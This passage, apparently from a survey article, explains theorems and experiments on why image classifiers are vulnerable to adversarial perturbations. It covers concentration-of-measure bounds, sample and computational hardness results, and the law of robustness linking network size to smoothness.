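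2. Expand it by b again. It now contains more than 99% of inputs.

An attacker with a budget of 2b can therefore cause an error on almost any input. Gaussian distributions and the uniform distribution on a cube have the required property in high dimensions. So does any distribution with independent coordinates, when distance is the number of coordinates that differ. In that case the attacker needs to change only on the order of √n of the n coordinates.

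Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, derived a limit for each class separately and named it the strong "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem requires the class to satisfy an inequality due to Talagrand, which Gaussians and many other smooth distributions with a single peak satisfy. Let σ be the noise level within the class and e the classifier's error rate on it. Once an ℓ2 budget ε exceeds

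ε* = σ√(2 ln(1/e))

robust accuracy on the class is at most exp(−(ε − ε*)²/(2σ²)). With 1% error, ε* is about 3σ, and a budget of 5σ limits robust accuracy to about 14.5%. The theorem gives no limit for a class on which the classifier is perfect.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, did not need the classifier to make errors. They assumed that a smooth function g generates each image from d independent Gaussian numbers, much as some image-generating networks do. If g has Lipschitz constant L and the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, the share of images within distance η of one that receives a different label is at least

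1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

For η = 2L this is 83%. If L is 1 and a typical image has length √d, a distance of 2L is 20% of the image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree can be fooled by many of the same changes, which may explain the transfer between networks that Szegedy and colleagues observed.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, considered the cube of all possible images, in which each of n pixel values lies between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest probability density of a class anywhere in the cube, so that U = 1 for a class spread evenly over it. If the classifier assigns the class's label to at most half of the cube, then the share of the class that it either gets wrong or could be made to get wrong by an ℓ2 change of length ε is at least

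1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

The exponent here includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). The proof again uses concentration. The inputs with other labels fill at least half of the cube, so the points farther than ε from all of them occupy very little volume. A class with bounded density cannot have much of its probability in such a small volume.

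For U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is over 99%, even though the diagonal of a 3,072-dimensional cube is about 55. But the result is very sensitive to U. If a class spreads evenly over the middle 90% of each pixel's range, its density is (1/0.9)^3,072, or about 10^140, and the formula gives no information until ε reaches about 10, 20 times the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. A classifier could protect such a class by giving it a small region of the cube with a wide margin around it, so this sensitivity is not just a weakness of the proof.

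The number of dimensions matters much less for ℓ∞ attacks. For example, if a classifier on the cube only checks whether the first pixel is brighter than one half, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change its answer on about 6% of evenly spread inputs, regardless of how many other pixels the image has. Shafahi and colleagues accordingly found that their ℓ∞ bound for the cube is weak and that no proof could strengthen it much.

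Dohmatob also states an ℓ∞ version of the "no free lunch" theorem, with a critical budget smaller by a factor of √n, but it cannot hold for every classifier. If the pixels are independent Gaussian variables and the classifier errs only when the first pixel is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, the attacker needs a budget of 2.33 standard deviations to reach an error from half of the inputs, whatever n is. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved that an error region of this kind is the best possible for such data.

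### Which inputs count as adversarial

Suppose an attacker changes x into x′. Some theorems count x′ as adversarial if the classifier's answer changes, some if the answer is wrong for x′, and others if the answer differs from the correct label of x. Robust accuracy, as defined at the start, uses the correct label of x. The three definitions nearly agree if the classifier is accurate and small changes do not alter the correct label, but they can give opposite results when a change does alter it.

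| Theorem | Main assumption about the data | x′ is adversarial if the answer | Covers perfect classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Evenly spread over a sphere | is wrong for x′ | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Concentrated distribution | is wrong for x′ | No |
| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies Talagrand's inequality | differs from the label of x | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of Gaussian numbers | changes | Yes |
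| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density on a sphere or cube | differs from the label of x | Yes |

The theorems of Gilmer, Mahloujifar and Dohmatob limit robustness in terms of the error rate, and the limit loosens as the error rate falls. They are therefore not trade-off theorems, since they allow a more accurate classifier to be more robust. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the most accurate classifiers are the least robust. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) explains that the two kinds of result are compatible because they define a wrong answer differently. In the Tsipras model, an answer is wrong if it differs from the original label, even when the attacked input looks more like the other class.

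The results of Fawzi and Shafahi apply even to a classifier that is always right, which makes them harder to reconcile with human vision. If such a classifier changes its answer within the budget, the correct label has changed too. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if small changes do not fool people, natural images cannot come from a very smooth function of very many Gaussian numbers. Similarly, on the cube, if people give the same label to every image within the budget, the image classes must be dense enough in places to make the bound of Shafahi and colleagues uninformative.

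### Measuring concentration in MNIST and CIFAR-10

The theorems about imperfect classifiers could still explain why real networks are vulnerable, since all real networks make errors. Whether they do depends largely on how pixel values vary together. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a picture is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25, about the figure for CIFAR-10, and that a classifier errs on 1% of pictures. If the values are independent, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can raise the error rate to at least 37%, whichever pictures the classifier gets wrong. If all the values rise and fall together, pictures differ only in overall brightness, and the standard deviation in that direction is 0.25 × √3,072, or 13.9. The classifier's errors can then be the brightest 1% of pictures, in which case the same budget raises the error rate only to 1.1%.

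Real images lie between these extremes. In a first test on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues used the directions in which the digits vary most to find a well-placed error region. It contained 1% of the digits and was 6.59 away from a digit on average. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, much closer than concentration required.

Fawzi and colleagues tested their bound with a network that generates pictures resembling CIFAR-10 from 100 Gaussian numbers. They calculated that for any classifier, a quarter of the pictures must have an adversarial change no longer than 10% of a typical picture's length. For an adversarially trained network, a change of 0.2% was enough. The bound therefore does not rule out a network 50 times as robust by this measure.

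In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues turned the question into a search for a region that contains at least a share α of a given set of images and takes in as few others as possible when expanded by ε. A classifier that erred only in this region would have a standard error of α and the lowest possible robust error. They cannot search every region, so for ℓ∞ attacks they place boxes around dense clusters of training images, treat everything outside the boxes as the error region and measure the result on test images. They proved that the best region of this type approaches the true optimum as the numbers of boxes and images grow together. With limited data, the search may miss a better region, so the method can overstate the unavoidable robust error.

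The 2021 study by Prescott and colleagues shows that the box method overstated, by a wide margin, how much of the data an expanded region must contain. They replaced the boxes with half-spaces, each with a flat boundary w·x + b = 0. Expanding a half-space moves this boundary by the largest shift an ℓ∞ attack can cause, ε‖w‖₁. Their algorithm looks for a direction w in which images vary widely compared with this shift, starting from the directions of greatest variation in the data. They checked it on artificial Gaussian data with 784 independent coordinates, where the exact answer is known. With α = 50% and a budget of one standard deviation, the expanded region should contain 84.13% of the data. The half-space method gave 84.18%, while the box method found no region that left any data uncovered after expansion.

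The table compares the regions found by both methods with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. Each cell gives the standard error followed by the robust error.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% / 7.24% | 1.25% / 1.75% | 1.20% / 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% / 18.13% | 5.22% / 6.28% | 12.70% / 52.96% |

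The CIFAR-10 network has a higher standard error than the regions it is compared with, but this explains little of the gap in robust error. When Mahloujifar and colleagues allowed the boxes a standard error of 14.2%, the robust error was 29.2%, far below the network's 53%. According to the half-space result, concentration does not rule out a classifier with about 95% standard accuracy and 93.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even at twice the usual budget, the best half-space had a robust error of only 7.3%. The best networks of 2024 had a robust accuracy of about 75% at the usual budget, and concentration does not explain this shortfall.

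These measurements do not prove that such a classifier can be built. The hypothetical classifier gives the correct label everywhere outside the half-space, and Prescott and colleagues note that it may not be learnable. The method also counts only answers that are wrong for the altered image, so it would not count a small change that turned an image of a cat into a genuine image of a dog. Researchers have measured the distances between images of different classes to find out whether they lie that close together.

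### Robustness requires small volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approached the problem from the other side and asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. They scale the data to lie within a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ under an ℓ2 budget ε, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ or more of its probability in a region with volume at most

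C · exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of the region in which the classifier gives that class's label. If the classes are equally common, a similar statement holds for all of them.

The proof shrinks the region that the classifier assigns to a class by removing the inputs that aren't safe. An input is safe only if every point within ε of it receives the same label, so this removes a layer of thickness ε from the region's boundary. In high dimensions, that layer contains almost all of the region's volume. For example, removing a layer of thickness 0.01 from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.99^3,072 of its volume, or about one part in 25 trillion. For most of a class to be safe, most of its probability must lie in the volume that remains.

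Concentrating each class in a small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if each class also keeps most of its probability more than 2ε away from the regions of the others. They illustrate this with two classes on a sphere. The first lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, and its density grows without limit toward P, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information about it. The second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A linear classifier separates the two, and in high dimensions an attacker who can move each point by at most 0.01 can fool it on only about 10% of the first class and almost none of the second.

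Pal and colleagues infer that natural images probably occupy very small volumes, because human vision classifies them fairly robustly. This indirect argument does not establish how small the volumes are or how well they are separated.

### The effect of image resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure these volumes in June 2026. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and pictures from ten AI image generators, and reduced each picture to several sizes to vary the number of dimensions without changing the subject. They drew a box around each class, with its sides along the directions in which the class varies. For an average class of seeds, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths was 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.054 at 96 × 96. The box's volume is this mean raised to the power of the number of dimensions, so it shrinks enormously as pictures get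 larger.

With volumes this small, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues falls below zero at realistic budgets. But the volume estimate relies on only 300 original pictures of each type of seed, plus flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered copies added to get more pictures than dimensions. A box around these pictures may be much smaller than the region that all possible pictures of the seeds would fill.

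Networks trained on larger pictures were easier to fool, though larger pictures might be expected to be safer if small volumes were enough for robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 networks, covering four designs, four kinds of training or defense, the three datasets and four resolutions. At each resolution, they took the most robust network and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, the change needed fell by a factor of about 6 for the food photographs and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures.

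They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. Shafahi and colleagues had earlier shown that resolution alone does not limit robustness. They enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of b × b identical pixels, and proved that the ℓ2 budget needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, so the mean squared change per pixel stays the same. Adversarially trained networks followed this scaling, but normally trained ones became more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, which must be a fault of the training. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, but networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool.

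A similar argument applies to photographs that gain real detail at higher resolution. A classifier for large pictures could average each block of pixels to produce a small picture, then pass it to a network trained on small pictures. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this classifier would be at least as hard to fool, by that measure, as the small-picture network. The best possible robustness therefore does not fall as resolution rises, though the robustness of trained networks does. But averaging away fine detail also loses the standard accuracy that the detail provides, and in these experiments the networks for larger pictures were usually more accurate.

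## Theorems in which a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn

The half-space measurements do not rule out a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 95% standard accuracy and 94% robust accuracy, but nobody has trained one. Another group of theorems covers problems in which an accurate and robust classifier exists but training fails to find it. The training set may be too small, the search may take too long, or the network may be too small to represent the classifier. Complete knowledge of the data would help with these problems, unlike those in the trade-off theorems, so the two groups of theorems imply different outcomes as datasets and networks grow.

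### Too few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, started from a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified almost all of its training pictures correctly, but only 47% of test pictures. Its standard accuracy on test pictures was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to carry over to new pictures.

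They reproduced this gap in a simple model. Two equally common classes have means θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, so that its coordinates have a typical size of 1. Every coordinate also has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which grows in proportion to d^(1/4). A learner who sees n examples can multiply each by its label, average the results to estimate θ, and use the estimate as the weights of a linear classifier. If the coordinates of θ are themselves Gaussian, the two accuracies are approximately

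standard accuracy = Φ( (√d/σ) · 1/s )

robust accuracy = Φ( (√d/σ) · (1/s − 0.8ε) )

where s = √(1 + σ²/n) is the typical size of a weight in the estimate. With few examples s is much larger than 1, because most of each weight is noise.

With d = 3,072 and σ = 4.47, a budget of ε = 0.5 is 0.11 standard deviations of the noise, close to the 0.13 of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Training on one example gives 99.7% standard accuracy but only about 1% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rises to 73% with five examples and almost 99% with ten. Errors in the weights have little effect on ordinary inputs because they mostly cancel in a sum of 3,072 terms. An ℓ∞ attacker, however, can shift that sum in proportion to the total absolute size of the weights, including the part that is noise.

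Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for 99% robust accuracy, for budgets up to ¼ that are not so small that one example suffices. They also proved that no other method can do much better. If

n ≤ c · ε²√d / log d

for a certain constant c, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy of about 50% on average, which is what a classifier that always gives the same answer achieves.

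In the proof, even an ideal learner's best estimate z of θ after n examples has coordinates of typical size √(n/(n + σ²)), which is small when n is much less than σ². To this learner, a new example of class y looks like a draw from a Gaussian distribution centered on yz. If no coordinate of z exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract yz from the example, which centers both classes on zero and leaves the learner no way to distinguish them. The largest of d Gaussian coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times the typical size, which produces the logarithm in the bound. The same change works against every algorithm trained on those examples, so the model also reproduces the transfer of attacks between networks.

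The logarithm makes the lower bound weak in moderate dimensions. In the case with 3,072 dimensions, the bound does not rule out robust learning from a single training example. With a million dimensions and σ = 19, one example still gives 99.7% standard accuracy, but any algorithm trained on three examples has a robust error of at least 48% at the same budget.

The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the type of data as well as its dimension. In a second model, every pixel is +1 or −1 and is slightly more likely than not to match the pattern of its class. One example again gives 99% standard accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every pixel to +1 or −1 undoes any attack that changes each pixel by less than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. Schmidt and colleagues found that a thresholding layer greatly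 reduced the number of training images that networks needed for robustness on MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

They also trained networks on SVHN, which contains more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Standard accuracy stopped rising at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did, as the Gaussian model predicts. The model could therefore explain low robust accuracy, but it does not readily explain the loss of standard accuracy, because in the model more examples improve both kinds of accuracy.

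### An exponential gap: "No Free Robustness"

In the Gaussian model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows only with the square root of the dimension. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs problems in which this number grows exponentially, although an accurate classifier requires no training data.

Each input has d features. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely, so they pick out a corner of a (d − 1)-dimensional cube. A function φ assigns a label, +1 or −1, to every corner. The last feature reveals this label on a tiny scale:

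x_d = δ · φ(x₁, …, x_{d−1}),  y = φ(x₁, …, x_{d−1})

There is one such problem for every possible φ. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of at least δ but less than 1. For any number n of training examples, let d be log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. The theorem has three parts:

- For every φ, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy.
- One learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy for every φ.
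- Every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over all φ and all training sets of size n.

For the first part, the classifier rounds each of the first d − 1 features to +1 or −1 and looks up φ at that corner. A change shorter than 1 cannot reverse the sign of any of these features, so the answer is always right. For the second part, the classifier outputs the sign of x_d.

1. Let the attacker set x_d to zero, which is a change of length δ. The altered input now identifies a corner and nothing else.
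2. Choosing φ at random from all possible labelings is the same as tossing a separate coin for each corner. The training set reveals the results at no more than n corners.
3. If the test input is at any other corner, its label is independent of everything the learner has seen. The learner's answer is right with probability exactly one half, whatever the algorithm.
4. The test input is at a corner from the training set with probability at most n/2^(d−1). Even if the learner is always right there, its robust accuracy is at most ½ + n/2^d.
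5. The choice of d makes 2^d at least 128n, so this is at most ½ + 1/128, or 50.8%.

With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, 23 features are enough. The cube then has about 4.2 million corners, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them.

The construction can also produce a loss of standard accuracy. If the budget is at least 2δ, the attacker can reverse the last feature instead of erasing it. At an unseen corner, a learner that relies on this feature is right on the ordinary input and wrong under attack, while one that ignores it is right half the time in both cases. Averaged over the labelings, standard and robust accuracy at unseen corners therefore add up to at most 100%, a trade-off that would disappear if the learner were given φ.

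The theorem depends on the labels having no pattern. Neighboring corners are as likely to have different labels as the same one, so a learner cannot generalize from one corner to the next. The labels of photographs do follow patterns, and networks generalize from the large-scale features of images. The theorem proves that a robust classifier can exist without being learnable from a reasonable amount of data. Whether CIFAR-10 resembles the construction is an empirical question, although Prach and Lampert found directions in its images that vary very little and still predict the label.

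They also proved that exponentially many examples are always enough. Suppose that inputs lie in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and that some classifier is perfectly robust to ℓ∞ changes of size δ. Then

n = 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

examples give an average robust accuracy of at least 99% against changes of size δ/2, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. The algorithm is nearest neighbor, which gives an input the label of the closest training example.

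1. Inputs with different labels are at least 2δ apart. Otherwise an attacker could move both to the same point, and the robust classifier would get one of them wrong.
2. Divide the cube into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes with sides no longer than δ. If a test input shares its box with a training example, the two are within δ of each other and have the same label.
3. After an attack of size δ/2, that example is at most 3δ/2 away, and every example with a different label is at least 3δ/2 away. Nearest neighbor still gives the right answer. (Exact ties have no effect if the attack is slightly smaller than δ/2.)
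4. A box with probability q contains the test input but no training example with probability q(1 − q)^n, which is at most 1/(en), where e is about 2.72. Adding this up over all the boxes gives at most 1/(37e), or just under 1%.

The formula requires about 10^3,700 pictures for protection against changes of 8/255 in 3,072 dimensions. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Prach and Lampert estimated an effective dimension of about 28 from how quickly the distance to the nearest training picture shrinks as the CIFAR-10 training set grows. Even with 28 dimensions, nearest neighbor would need about 10^31 pictures for typical neighbors to be close enough. Other algorithms may need far fewer, because they can use patterns in the data that nearest neighbor ignores.

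### When correct extra examples raise the error

The low standard accuracy of adversarially trained networks may also result from limited data. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) studied a problem in which the true function is linear, the labels contain no noise and a perfectly robust model exists. They proved that adding correctly labeled examples to the training set can still make the trained model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

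A case with three features shows this. Let the true coefficients be (1, 0, 1), and let the training set contain one input, (0, 0, 1), with label 1. Many coefficient vectors fit this example. Suppose the learner picks the shortest, as some common training methods do for linear models. It then chooses (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in the first coefficient.

A second training input, (1, 1, 0), serves as an altered copy of the first and also has the correct label 1. The shortest vector that fits both examples is (½, ½, 1). The error in the first coefficient has halved, but the second coefficient, which was right, is now wrong by ½. If the features are independent with mean zero, and the first has variance 1 and the second variance 10, the average squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to (1 + 10) × ¼ = 2.75.

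The general formula splits this change into a benefit and a possible cost. Let v be the part of the true coefficients that the extra examples newly determine, and let w be the part that remains undetermined. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the inputs,

old error − new error = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

Here v is (½, ½, 0) and w is (½, −½, 0). The first term, 2.75, is the benefit of the extra information. The second is −4.5, so the error rises by 1.75. The second term is zero if the inputs vary equally in every direction, or if the training data determine all the coefficients, making w zero. The error therefore rises because the learning rule favors short vectors and there are too few examples to correct this bias.

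Raghunathan and colleagues give a more visual example with a function shaped like a staircase. A learner that fits the smoothest curve through a few points on the stairs will draw a straight line, which is nearly right everywhere. If the curve must also fit the flat step around each point, it swings away from the staircase elsewhere. With points on every step, it would follow the whole staircase. On CIFAR-10, too, they found that the difference in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew.

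Their remedy is robust self-training, a method that three papers from 2019 had introduced to raise robust accuracy. It has two stages:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way on the labeled pictures, and use it to label a large collection of unlabeled ones.
2. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

The first model is not robust, but the inputs it labels are unperturbed, so most of its labels are right. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), an earlier paper by the same group, found that using these labels mostly removes the trade-off in the staircase example, because the straight line gives good labels for steps that the labeled points miss.

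For the linear problem with unlimited unlabeled inputs, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training never raises the standard error. They require the final model to fit the labeled data exactly and to give the same output for an input and all its allowed alterations. Of the models that meet these conditions, they choose the one whose predictions on the unlabeled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary model. The conditions are linear, and the true coefficients meet them. Moving a point to the nearest place in a set defined by linear conditions never takes it farther from any member of the set, so the final model is at least as close to the truth as the ordinary one. Its robust error equals its standard error because allowed alterations do not change its output.

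No such proof exists for neural networks, so the evidence is experimental. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabeled images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step gradient attack, which may have overstated the accuracy.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
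| Ordinary, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabeled pictures improved both accuracies for both methods. They reduced adversarial training's loss of standard accuracy from 7.9 to 4.6 percentage points, measured against ordinary networks trained on the same pictures. The experiment cannot separate three possible causes of the remaining loss: the limited number of pictures, wrong labels and a real conflict in the data.

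Robust training on limited data does not always reduce standard accuracy. Against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, training on the worst of ten random alterations gave 95.0% standard accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. Robust self-training raised standard accuracy to 95.8% and robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%. The size of any loss in standard accuracy therefore depends on which alterations the network must resist.

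### Too much computing time

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, argued that the number of examples is often not the main obstacle to learning a robust classifier. Suppose the true distribution is one of N candidates, each with a robust classifier. A learner can try all N classifiers on the training set and keep the one with the lowest robust error. The paper proves that this works with a number of examples proportional to log N, so about d examples are enough even for 2^d candidates.

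Prach and Lampert's theorem is consistent with this. Their family contains one problem for each of the 2^(2^(d−1)) possible labelings, so the logarithm of the number of problems is exponential in d. The number of examples needed for robust learning thus depends on how many problems are possible before the learner sees any data. Bubeck and colleagues show that this number of examples stays moderate if a neural network of reasonable size can generate data close to the true distribution. For photographs, that assumption is more plausible than the assumption that labels are completely arbitrary.

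But trying every candidate can take exponential time. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task and proved that no faster method works in the statistical query model, a standard model of learning. An algorithm in this model can query averages over the distribution, which it receives with a small error, but it has no access to individual examples. Most common learning methods fit this description, including gradient descent, which needs only average gradients.

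The hard part of the task is to find a hidden set of directions in a high-dimensional space. The data look Gaussian in every other direction. In the hidden ones, the two classes are well separated, but many of their moments (averages of powers and products of the coordinates) match those of a Gaussian, so simple averages reveal almost nothing. The task has three properties:

- A simple linear classifier learns it quickly, but is not robust.
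- A moderate number of examples contains enough information for a classifier that resists large changes.
- A statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn a classifier that resists even small changes.

Algorithms outside this model could be faster, but such exceptions are rare. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) later replaced the restriction on algorithms with a standard assumption from cryptography. The robust classifier it proves to exist is also as robust as possible, tolerating changes about as large as the examples themselves.

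These results show that, for artificial tasks designed to be hard, a robust classifier can exist and the data can contain enough information to identify it, yet there may be no practical way to find it. They leave open whether recognizing ordinary objects in adversarially altered images is such a task.

### Classifiers that are too simple

A learner cannot find a robust classifier outside the family it searches, even with unlimited data and computing time. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives two examples. In the first, each of n features equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. With 20,000 features, a linear classifier that adds them up is right 99.8% of the time. Random noise of up to ½ in each feature barely affects it. But an attacker who can change each feature by up to ½ makes the classifier fail completely, because the attacker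 can shift the sum by 10,000 and the sum is on average only 400 from zero.

A classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 is 99.8% accurate with or without the attack. The trade-off therefore comes from using linear classifiers, not from the data. A linear classifier that uses a single feature is fully robust at this budget but right only 51% of the time. Each additional feature can improve its standard accuracy but also lets the attacker shift its output further. Nakkiran proved a trade-off of this kind for all linear classifiers whose weights are 0 or 1.

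In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the weak features are continuous, so no rounding can undo the attack. A conflict between standard and robust accuracy in experiments could therefore come from either the data or the limits of the network, and measuring the two accuracies is not enough to tell which.

Rounding is only a small addition to a linear classifier, but Nakkiran's second example requires a far more complex robust classifier. Each input combines a list z of zeros and ones with one extra feature, ε · g(z), and the label is g(z). Prach and Lampert later used essentially the same hypercube construction, with a different reason for the difficulty. Nakkiran chose a g that no program can compute much better than by guessing unless it runs for exponential time. The attacker can erase the extra feature, so any robust classifier has to compute g from z, and even someone who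 knew g could not write a fast one.

People recognize photographs quickly and are not fooled by small changes, so the exponential version cannot describe ordinary image recognition. A milder version might, because, as Nakkiran notes, g only has to be too hard for current networks. In that case, somewhat larger networks could succeed.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general relation between size and smoothness. Consider n training examples in d dimensions with noisy labels, and a family of functions with p adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a network. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels. If a function in the family fits the training data with an average squared error clearly below σ², its Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least of the order of

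√(nd/p)

A model usually needs about n parameters to fit n examples. It needs about nd to fit them with a moderate Lipschitz constant. The theorem assumes that the weights are not extremely large, that the inputs are scaled so that two of them are typically about 1 apart, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of the concentration of measure described earlier.

The idea of the proof is simplest when the labels are randomly +1 or −1 and the functions fit them exactly. This sketch omits constants and logarithms.

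1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. The region where it equals +1 and the region where it equals −1 are at least 2/L apart. In a concentrated distribution, two regions that far apart cannot both be large, and the smaller has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. About half of the n examples have the label that belongs to the smaller region. The chance that the function fits all of them is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
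3. A family with p adjustable numbers contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

The bound comes from counting functions, regardless of how they are trained, so better training cannot avoid it. It is also close to the best possible, because a function made of one smooth bump around each training example fits the data with a moderate Lipschitz constant and needs only n(d + 1) parameters, d for each bump's position and one for its label.

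For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 1.5 × 10⁸. WideResNet-70-16, a large network that researchers often use for adversarial training on this dataset, has 267 million weights, which is already above the threshold. The law therefore does not explain the network's low robust accuracy when it is trained only on the original pictures. Some researchers add pictures from image generators. With 50 million of these, nd is about 1.5 × 10¹¹, or 575 times the number of weights, and the bound on the Lipschitz constant rises to about 24.

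Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing the number of pixels with a smaller effective dimension, because images do not fill the space of all pixel values. With Prach and Lampert's estimate of 28, nd for the 50 million synthetic pictures falls to 1.4 × 10⁹, only about five times the number of weights, and the bound is about 2.3. The choice of dimension therefore determines whether the network must be much larger or only slightly larger under the law. An effective dimension for isoperimetry also depends on how widely the images spread, so an estimate based on neighbor distances may not be suitable.

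Bubeck and Sellke applied the same reasoning to earlier experiments on MNIST, in a comparison they call highly speculative. The networks in those experiments became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million weights. The law predicts 1 to 10 million for effective dimensions between 15 and 150, whereas an estimate based only on the number of training examples would be in the tens of thousands. For ImageNet they estimate 10 to 100 billion weights, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of the time had.

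**Limits of the law.** The law gives a minimum size but does not guarantee that a larger network will be robust, since a network with more than nd weights can still have an enormous Lipschitz constant. A high constant also does not prove that a classifier is easy to fool, because it measures the steepest change anywhere, while robust accuracy depends on how the classifier behaves near test images. The theorem uses ℓ2 distance and squared error, whereas most CIFAR-10 results use ℓ∞ attacks and count wrong labels. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) closes part of this gap by extending the law to classifiers, which also need on the order of nd weights to combine low training error with stable, confident answers.

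The law also applies only to functions that fit some of the noise in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a network need not obey the bound if its training stops before it fits that noise. This matters for large synthetic datasets, which a network of fixed size may never fit so closely.

Later work has relaxed the law's assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that the law fails for some three-layer networks with unlimited weights, but *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that it holds for two-layer networks with unlimited weights, up to a logarithmic factor. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extended the law to inputs with a weaker, exponential form of concentration, though the bound is weaker in some cases.

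*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the concentration assumption and assumes only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. The lower bound then falls to the order of √(n/p), so a number of weights proportional to n might be enough. For CIFAR-10 with 50 million synthetic pictures, the bound is about 0.4 for WideResNet-70-16, and the network is large enough by this measure. One cannot tell which of the two requirements applies to real images without knowing how concentrated they are.

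Wu and colleagues also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) for networks of any size. As more points crowd into a bounded region, some come very close together, and a function that fits their noisy labels has to change steeply between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that big data can hurt robustness. The effect requires a dataset exponentially large in d. With 50 million pictures, n^(1/d) is 1.006 for 3,072 dimensions and only 1.9 for an effective dimension of 28. The harm also comes from fitting noise, so the result gives no reason to expect that more pictures would make a network less robust if it learned the underlying pattern instead.

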